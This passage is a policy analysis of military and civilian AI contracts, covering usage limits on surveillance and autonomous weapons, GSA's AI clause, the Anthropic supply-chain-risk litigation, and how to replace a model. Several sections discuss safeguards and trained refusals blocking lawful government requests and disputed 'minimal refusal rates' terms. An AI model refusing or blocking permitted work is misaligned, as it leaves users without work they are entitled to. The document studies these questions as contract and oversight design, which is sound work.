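| Effect of a later change in the law | None | None, according to OpenAI; the published text is unclear | Unclear, because the limit refers to "applicable laws" | "Lawful" changes with the law; the sentence on surveillance and weapons does not mention it |
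| Role of intention | No such condition reported | None, but only "unconstrained" monitoring counts | Only intentional or deliberate surveillance counts | "Not intended for" describes a purpose |
| Remedy | A contract claim, or withholding new versions | Termination, according to OpenAI | The same | None reported |

### Who interprets the limit, and under which law

Tillipman thinks the main difference between Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that didn't depend on existing law or policy, while OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and Pentagon policies that the government interprets. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about what those laws allow, the Pentagon acts on its own reading and OpenAI can complain afterwards, perhaps months or years later.

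The sentence on weapons, for example, applies only where some rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A weapon that had passed the Pentagon's senior review might therefore fall outside the ban. OpenAI's public red line, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, is broader than the sentence meant to implement it. OpenAI would point to its other protections, chiefly its decision to supply its models only through the cloud.

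OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change, such as the Pentagon loosening its own policies, would not widen what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models. Tillipman accepts in Washington Technology that such a term would restrict the Pentagon more than existing law does, but finds only limited support for it in the published text.

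The text dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, and the reference to Pentagon directives on intelligence is also undated. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, don't determine which version applies. An unpublished clause may fix all of these authorities as they stood in February 2026. Which version applies became a practical question in June, when the White House ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09.

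### "Intentionally" and "should not"

The word "intentionally" narrows OpenAI's March amendment. Suppose an analyst tracking a cargo ship asks the model to reconstruct its last ten voyages, and the answer includes the movements, phone contacts and home town of an American crew member. Tillipman warns that whether this counts as surveillance could come to depend more on how someone describes the task than on what the model produced about the person.

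There is a reasonable case for the word, because foreign reports often mention Americans and no intelligence service could promise that a summary would never do so. Without some condition about intention, the Pentagon might regularly breach the contract by accident. Tillipman suggests two ways to keep the condition from making the ban ineffective. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable side effects, or it could require a procedure whenever an output has such an effect. In the crew member's case, the procedure might be to flag the output in the log, bar further searches on the name, and give the agency's lawyers a monthly count.

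According to OpenAI's announcement, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is much easier to check than one that depends on an analyst's intent, because an auditor can establish which agency holds an account. The borderline cases would be naval or army intelligence units that are not agencies in their own right, so the agreement should list the bodies it excludes.

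Google's reported wording uses "should not", which contract drafters normally use for a recommendation, rather than "shall not", which they use for a prohibition. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The phrase about human oversight also comes at the end of the sentence, after both surveillance and weapons, so a reader could conclude that the agreement accepts mass domestic surveillance if a person supervises it properly. But Google's wording is more specific than OpenAI's published terms in naming target selection, which is the main use of systems like Maven.

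### What a company can do about a breach

OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, and that it doesn't expect this to happen. Tillipman objects that the forbidden use would already have taken place, and that termination withdraws the whole service when the dispute may concern only one use. The company would also have to follow any rules on notice and correction in the contract, and those rules are not public.

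The Washington Technology article nevertheless gives a good reason for writing existing law into a contract. OpenAI could not normally sue because the government violated somebody else's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. If the contract repeats the constitutional limit, the same conduct also breaches OpenAI's own agreement, which gives the company a claim. Critics who say that OpenAI's terms merely restate the law overlook this.

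The claim is useful only if OpenAI learns of the breach, and OpenAI says its classifiers make that possible. Combining Anthropic's stronger wording with OpenAI's better view of how its model is used would have been more effective than what either company obtained.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

Suppose a shipping analyst asks an OpenAI model how smugglers hide explosives in a ship's hold, and a classifier blocks the request even though it is lawful and part of the analyst's job. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has full discretion over the classifier. Tillipman asks which prevails, and the published terms do not settle the question.

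The permission applies to uses consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of those protocols. The Pentagon could reply that the phrase means its own protocols, or that a filter OpenAI recently changed is not well established. OpenAI might add that permission to use a product for any lawful purpose is not a promise that the product can do everything lawful.

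The van argument is sound as contract drafting, but it gives OpenAI limited protection in practice because the January strategy directs the Pentagon to look for models without such constraints. Altman seemed to recognise this when he spoke to OpenAI's staff in March. He hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

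According to Axios, Google resolved the conflict in the government's favour by agreeing to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. An officer whose question is blocked then knows whom to call, but the settings offer no protection against a government that wants them turned off.

A contract could take a middle position. It might make the provider's blocks final for a short list of agreed categories and require the provider to lift any other block within an hour of a written request from a named official. The smuggling question would then reach the model the same morning, while a request to track Americans would stay blocked. Both parties would record every exception so they could later tell whether officials were using the procedure to correct mistakes or to gradually weaken the list.

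### The contract papers released in September 2026

Tillipman complained in March that OpenAI had used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably, and that nobody could judge its terms without knowing what type of contract contained them. The papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit largely resolve this. They list OpenAI's classified deployment among the amendments to its July 2025 prototype agreement, which suggests that the deployment falls under an "other transaction" agreement and that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply. Google also described its classified deal as an amendment to an existing contract, according to Reuters.

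The four agreements of July 2025 share most of their structure. The Pentagon's AI office announced them together, with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve military advantage or decision-making. They also agreed to the exchange of test data, briefings and risk forecasts described earlier, to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Later versions added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

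The shared language also anticipates "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon. The term "autonomous systems" alone is weak evidence for that, because it also covers unarmed survey drones. But it is broad enough that two parties could easily sign the same contract with different machines in mind.

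The fully redacted "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment is the most likely place for a rule on blocked requests. If the section contains one, OpenAI and the Pentagon may have settled the conflict that Tillipman identified, but outsiders can't tell in whose favour. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, which would fit the report that Google gave up any veto, although those papers don't cover the two companies' classified work.

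The dispute over the "minimal refusal rates" clause is partly a problem of record-keeping. The Intercept found the clause in a version of the OpenAI contract numbered P00003. A document both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number. OpenAI says it rejected the clause in draft. The signed document doesn't disprove this, but makes it harder to check, since two different texts could have carried the same number. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that somebody had confused the released files with the executed contract. If the government's own lawyer could not say for certain which text was final, an officer who needed to know the contract's limits during an operation could not have done so either.

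Even if the clause had been final, "minimal" would have been hard to apply. A model that refuses one request in a thousand could satisfy or breach the clause, depending on which request it refuses.

### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

GSA proposed a similar permission for civilian contracts. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. According to Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. Tillipman notes that it would also have prohibited a system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The contract would thus have resolved the question of blocked requests against the provider, though not necessarily in practice.

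GSA scaled back its proposed clause in June after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the second draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. The supplier would keep ownership of its model and would not have to disclose its weights or source code.

GSA released the final clause in late September, effective 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own buying rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to include it in a revision of the Schedule on 6 November. Agencies that once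 inherited only the vendor's terms from the Schedule would then inherit the government's clause as well.

The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, though a usage policy might apply if it limits a use the clause doesn't mention. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. If GSA ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the order's value.

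The clause also protects "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works or what it is interested in. This civilian concern has a military parallel, since an outsider who sees a question about one cargo ship can learn which ship the navy is watching.

GSA also changed its approach to flow-down. The June draft set separate duties for four roles: developing the model, operating it, integrating it and delivering the finished service. The final clause drops these roles and defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this during the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

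The change spares small developers from duties over data they never handle, but it leaves a gap for static copies. A provider that delivers its model and then sees no government data may not count as a subcontractor. The integrator would still have to report weakened guardrails within seven days, but the provider, which knows what it changed in training, might have no duty to tell the integrator. An agency buying a static copy should ask for a separate term requiring the provider to do so.

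### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

GSA's clause doesn't govern the Pentagon's other transactions, and so far Congress has given little direction on what those should contain. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to write model contract terms on AI, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The terms, which intelligence agencies don't have to use, cover rights in technical data and datasets and are meant to encourage competition and reduce dependence on proprietary information.

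The Senate committee's draft for 2027 sets rules for autonomous systems and their operators. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require those systems to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy. That would make "lawful" more specific in every contract that uses the word, but it would leave open whether a provider's filter may block a lawful request.

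The House drafts came closer to addressing contract terms. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* included a section limiting certain clauses in commercial contracts and another amending the authority for other transactions. A subcommittee text proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

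*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate had only a committee version. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its research title includes a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems. The document was still a bill on that date, so contract drafters should not assume that a provision from an earlier committee text has become law.

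### Terms a contract should settle

The parties can deal with most of these failures in a few pages, provided they do it before the model is in use:

- Which document governs. The contract should state its type and the number and date of the current version, and every later version should get a new number. OpenAI and the Pentagon are still explaining which text P00003 was.
- What each party must pass on. Every contract in the chain should repeat the usage limit and the duty to repeat it, and the government's own contract should contain the limit. In the navy example, one missing duty let every company deny responsibility.
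- What the provider owes the integrator. A provider of a static copy should promise to report known faults and weakened safeguards even if it never handles government data, because GSA's definition of a subcontractor may leave it out.
- What the limits mean. "Surveillance" should have a definition that covers purchased data and information about Americans that turns up in other work. Otherwise the word "intentionally" may excuse most of what the limit was meant to prevent.
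- Whether a limit binds. Drafters should write "shall not" and attach any condition about human oversight to the use it qualifies, which Google's reported wording fails to do.
- Which version of the law applies. If the parties want to freeze a policy, they should name it and add "as in effect on" a date. OpenAI's published sentence on human control has no date.
- Who interprets a limit while the parties disagree. The contract should name an official on each side, a deadline, and what happens to the disputed use in the meantime. Under OpenAI's published terms, the Pentagon can act first and argue later.
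- What happens when a safeguard blocks a lawful request. The parties should decide which blocks stand, who may lift the others and how quickly. "All lawful purposes" and "full discretion" can't both prevail.
- How often the model may refuse. A shared set of test questions, with an agreed result for each, would tell both sides more than the word "minimal" in the disputed draft.
- Who can see evidence of a breach. A provider without access to prompts needs a report from somebody who has it, and Congress needs to see the oversight terms even when the public version is blacked out.
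- What a party can do short of ending the contract. The parties should allow for suspending a single use and for a quick independent decision, since termination comes after the damage and an other transaction has no disputes process unless they write one.

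## Disagreement, withdrawal and replacement of a model

Good contract terms can't keep two organisations working together once one wants something the other won't give. Each party then has several options, and how these affect the model's users depends largely on how the provider supplies the model.

### What each party can do

A provider that dislikes new terms can decline them and continue under the old ones for as long as the contract lasts. It can also withhold its next model, or end the contract if the terms allow. The government can stop buying, end the contract, or try to compel the provider to deliver. It can also exclude the provider, which keeps the provider's products out of other contractors' work for the government.

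| Step | Static copy already installed | Service run by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Provider declines new terms | Keeps running under the old terms | Keeps running until the contract ends |
| Provider withholds new versions | Keeps running, but falls behind newer models | Stays at the present version, if the provider maintains it |
| Provider ends the contract | Still works, but the government may lose its licence to use it | Stops when the provider switches it off |
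| Government excludes the supplier | Runs until officials remove it | Runs until officials disconnect it |
| Government compels supply | Changes little, because the government already has the copy | Might keep the service running |

Forcing a company to train a new, more compliant model works poorly because officials can't easily tell whether it did the job as well as it could have. An order for steel is easier to check, since officials can weigh the delivery.

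The integrator has the least say in the dispute and can't settle it. But it has to remove the model, install a replacement and show that the result works, while its customer expects the system to keep running.

### From the GenAI.mil talks to the February deadline

The dispute that led to Claude's removal from the Pentagon's classified networks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing a deployment on GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the dispute's history as undisputed fact in its August order.

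Emil Michael and Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft language from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the department decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

During the talks, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog's summary of the later appeals ruling. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that the company did not object to that use. The California court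 found no record of what had worried the executive or of any attempt to stop the use.

Anthropic could not have stopped a static copy of its model anyway. But a provider that can't see how its model is used has to ask someone, and a question relayed by an integrator during a tense negotiation can easily sound like a threat. If each side named a contact and they agreed on a way to ask about past uses, such questions would become routine.

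Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no other vendor had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs.

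The California court noted that one threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other implied that it was a danger to national security. Both could be true, since a state can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But such a state would normally try to secure the supply or find a substitute before cutting the supplier off.

### The designations and the phase-out

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would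 have forced AWS to choose between hosting Claude for its other customers and working for the Pentagon. Hegseth also declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

The formal determinations came on 3 March, under two separate laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the prohibition to contractors' work for the department.

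Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. An agency that uses a model to draft documents can switch it off in an afternoon, but the Pentagon had built Claude into systems it was using during a war.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to be brought in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March the California court suspended the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation challenged there, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to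 a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a conflict.

Meanwhile, parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity. According to news reports in the California court's record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

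### The two supply-chain laws

The two laws are alike in purpose but differ in wording, and much of the difference between the rulings comes from that.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General term for that conduct | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
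| General term for the effect | "Otherwise degrade" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | No standard procedure for notice in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court in Anthropic's case | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2-1, 25 September |

Both laws also require the official to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

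### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his risk memorandum of its increasingly hostile manner in the press. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the designation was arbitrary. The ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic exceeded the Pentagon's legal authority. Lin ruled for the government on the claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and on claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

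In assessing Anthropic's influence over Claude, Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the company can't access a model after delivery. Michael's memorandum identified no technical route for a "backdoor". The record also contained no discussion of the less intrusive measures that the law required officials to consider. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

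In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, began with Anthropic's influence over Claude before delivery. Their opinion notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Maduro episode added uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic's point that it has no remote "kill switch" did not help its case, because the company shapes each new version and, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

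CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority then brought this influence under the 2018 law by using ordinary definitions. To "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it. Neither requires bad intentions; the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk.

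Judge Henderson dissented. Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On this reading, the term did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

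The majority's reading of "any person" is more convincing, since Congress chose wider words in 2018 than it had for § 3252. But Henderson's reading of "manipulate" seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotaged supply chains. The majority's definition also covers almost every commercial model, because all the main providers train theirs to refuse some requests. OpenAI, which says it has full discretion over its safety stack, fits the definition at least as well as Anthropic did. The requirement to consider milder measures could have limited the law's reach, but the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "making a clean break" to examining each contractor's use of Claude.

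### Where the rulings conflict

The courts disagree less about the statutes than about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but it disagreed about whether notice after the event was enough. It pointed out that Anthropic had received the supporting material on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

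The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. In the free speech passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, the majority observed that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected a contract term. Lin observed that the usage limits had also gone unpunished for two years, and that the Pentagon acted only once the quarrel became public.

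Timing can't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The other evidence is mixed. Michael's "very close" email suggests that the department mostly wanted a contract, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account of the motive but makes it hard to believe that the department really feared sabotage. The government also told the California court that, whatever its contractual rights, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model". If that was the concern, agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have removed it.

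For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects contractors' other business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

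By 20 November, the court had not ruled on the request for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant one because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast. A government planning its supply of models shouldn't assume that either ruling will last.

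### Contractors caught between the two sides

The designations changed contractors' behaviour before any court had ruled on them. Defence contractors began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to another model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

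Trade associations told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members didn't know what to do about products that Claude had helped to make. If an engineer used Claude to write part of a logistics program, the code stays in the program after the model is removed. The regulations under § 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, but a cautious company might remove such equipment anyway to avoid an argument with its largest customer.

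This makes declining new terms much more expensive for a provider than losing one contract. In an estimate made for a lawsuit, Anthropic said it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026, if the full set of measures stood. Even a fraction of that loss would give the next provider a strong reason to accept whatever the Pentagon proposed.

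### Moving the classified work to other models

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon's 180 days ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the work on Palantir's platform, including Maven, had moved "months ago".

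The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude altogether, according to a BBC story of 5 October summarised by the South Korean reporter 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The department missed its original deadline because so many systems contained Claude. It seems to have met Michael's later target, or missed it by a few days. The Korean summary gives the delay as about two months, but its dates suggest little more than one. The move took roughly seven months from Hegseth's announcement.

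Michael gave no cost and didn't explain whether the 90 per cent referred to systems, users or requests. The work itself is easier to outline. To replace Claude in the shipping analysts' tool, an integrator would have to:

- rewrite the standing instructions, because wording tuned to one model often works less well with another;
- adapt the connections to tools such as the ship register, and check that the new model calls them correctly;
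- reset any filters and repeat the tests for planted instructions and closed folders;
- compare the new model's answers with Claude's on the same questions, including the ones Claude refused;
- update the security documents and get the authorising official's agreement.

If another model replaced Claude, officials would need to renew their approval for using the answers in boarding decisions, because the earlier approval was based on Claude's error rate. Analysts who had learned the mistakes Claude tends to make would have to learn the new model's.

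Maven was among the most sensitive of the systems, yet it switched models before others did. Palantir's platform already connected users to several companies' models, which probably made the change easier. The switch gives some practical support to Wei and Shu's design for replaceable models, but it is also consistent with the design's main weakness, since the Pentagon replaced the model and kept the integrator.

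Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. These are users' impressions, passed on by an official with a stake in the result. The users may also have been comparing new models with old ones, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude while removing it. Testing the models on the same set of tasks would show whether the switch improved accuracy or mainly brought the systems up to date.

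### Preparing for the next replacement

Michael said that, even apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, because any provider can fall behind its rivals. A government can prepare for a change of model whatever the cause, and the cheapest preparations come first.

The contract should let the government keep using the last installed version for a fixed time after either side ends the agreement. With a static copy, this mainly requires extending the licence, but with a provider-run service, the provider has to promise to keep the same version and its filters running. The usage limits should stay in force during that time. Otherwise the government could escape them by ending the contract, and the provider would have a reason to refuse any transition.

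The notice period should match the time a switch takes. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days and needed about 210, even with political pressure to hurry, so nine months would be a reasonable starting point for a comparable set of systems. A single summarising tool might need only two months. The notice period should bind both sides. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms, and a provider that switched off a service to the Pentagon at three days' notice would cause far more damage.

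The government should also own a set of test questions with agreed answers, and store it separately from the integrator's product. Analysts can add cases from their ordinary work, such as each time they catch a model confusing two ships. The government should hide some of the questions from every provider, because a model trained on them would score well without necessarily being better. With this set, testers can start comparing a new model on the day it arrives instead of spending weeks deciding what a good answer looks like.

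A common interface lets the platform send the same request to any approved model and handle the answer in the same way. The integrator should keep instructions and tool connections usable by other models, and record anything that works with only one model. These instructions and connections can matter more than a choice of models. An official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of software access to GenAI.mil and the inability to build agents there. Another model on the portal would not fix either problem.

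A second model counts as a replacement only if officials have authorised it on the same network and approved it for the same tasks. It should also remain available when the first does not. An outage at a shared host will make both models unavailable, and a second provider with the same objection to a use will also refuse that use.

Finally, the parties should rehearse switching models. Once or twice a year, the integrator could move a few analysts to the second model for a week while the others keep using the first. The rehearsal would reveal forgotten dependencies, such as a report template that only Claude fills in correctly, and show how long a full switch would take. It would also establish who can order the switch before an emergency requires one.

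### Is a standby worth its cost?

Keeping a replacement model ready costs money every year, and the customer may never need it. A second model means another licence, another round of tests after each update, and more work for authorising officials who are already overloaded. A common interface can also reduce performance, because it tends to leave out features that only one provider offers, so a commander might reasonably prefer one excellent system to two mediocre ones.

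The objection holds when a standby's yearly cost exceeds the losses it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a standby costs a tenth of the system's yearly value and would cut an interruption from six months to two weeks. Each time the government loses a supplier, the standby saves 24 weeks of use, or about 46 per cent of a year's value. It therefore pays for itself only if the yearly chance of losing a supplier is above roughly 22 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a permanently running standby is hard to justify for many systems, such as one that summarises shipping reports, which staff could read themselves for a few weeks.

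Whether a standby model is worth its cost also depends on what the system does and how the model is supplied. If a failure could kill people, a navy can't value a missed warning as a share of its software budget. Claude's removal didn't cause a six-month interruption, because the installed copies kept working while the Pentagon tested alternatives. The right to continued use therefore provided much of the protection of a standby at almost no cost. The Pentagon has now moved at least some of that work to OpenAI, which says it runs its safety stack itself. A provider with that role could withdraw far more abruptly than Anthropic could, so the Pentagon needs a tested second model more than it did when it relied on Claude.

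## A worked example: a summarising tool on a secret network

In this invented case, sixty analysts in a navy intelligence office receive about 900 secret reports a week and can't read them all. The office buys a tool that collects the reports on a subject, such as one port, and writes a one-page summary with a link to each source paragraph. The analysts then choose which reports to read in full. The task is realistic, since Anthropic lists intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

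The navy has one contract, with the integrator that built the tool. The integrator has separate contracts with a model provider and a cloud host. The provider forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and every contract in the chain repeats that limit.

Inside the navy, the head of analysis decides what the tool is for, the data office owns the reports, the security office manages accounts, and an authorising official accepts the security risk.

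### The map for a static copy

In the first version, the integrator installs a static copy of the model on the host's accredited machines. The table gives the answers to the mapping method's four questions at twelve control points, one per row. A row is "split" if any party with the right to act at that point lacks the ability to do so, and "blind" if the party answerable for that point cannot see what happens there. The navy's offices count as one party.

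| Control point | Right | Ability | Sight | Answerability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model version | Head of analysis | Integrator | Navy, integrator | Head of analysis | Split |
| Changing a trained refusal | Provider | Provider | Navy, integrator | Provider | Blind |
| Changing a filter around the model | Head of analysis | Integrator | Navy, integrator | Integrator | Split |
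| Connecting a new set of reports | Data office | Integrator | Navy, integrator | Integrator | Split |
| Opening or closing an account | Security office | Security office | Navy, integrator | Security office | None |
| Accepting the security risk | Authorising official | Authorising official | Navy, integrator, host | Authorising official | None |
| Checking summaries for errors | Head of analysis | Head of analysis | Navy, integrator | Head of analysis | None |
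| Enforcing the provider's usage limit | Provider | Navy, integrator | Navy, integrator | Head of analysis | Split |
| Correcting a fault in the model | Provider | Provider | Navy, integrator | Provider | Blind |
| Suspending the tool | Head of analysis | Navy, integrator, host | Navy, integrator, host | Head of analysis | None |
| Approving a new use | Head of analysis | Head of analysis | Navy, integrator | Head of analysis | None |
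| Ending the model contract | Provider, integrator | Integrator | Navy, integrator | Integrator | Split |

In the last row, "ability" means being able to take the model out of use. The provider can end the licence, but only someone with access to the machines can remove the copy.

Two of the navy's entries follow from existing rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, section 6602 of the annual defence act requires heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the AI they buy, so checking the summaries is the navy's job. The White House memorandum of June 2026 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties, which is a good reason to make a navy official responsible for each new use.

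The table would have been worse if it had copied CoSAI's matrix, which marks the customer organisation as "not involved" in a model's safety systems. The filter row would then have left out the official who decides on the filters.

### The map for a service with provider-run safeguards

In the second version, the provider runs the model and its filters in the host's secret cloud. The provider's cleared staff can read prompts and answers. The provider has full discretion over the filters, as OpenAI says it has in its Pentagon agreement, but needs the navy's consent to change the model version.

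| Control point | Right | Ability | Sight | Answerability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model version | Head of analysis | Provider | Navy, integrator, provider | Head of analysis | Split |
| Changing a trained refusal | Provider | Provider | Navy, integrator, provider | Provider | None |
| Changing a filter around the model | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | None |
| Connecting a new set of reports | Data office | Integrator | Navy, integrator | Integrator | Split |
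| Opening or closing an account | Security office | Security office | Navy, integrator | Security office | None |
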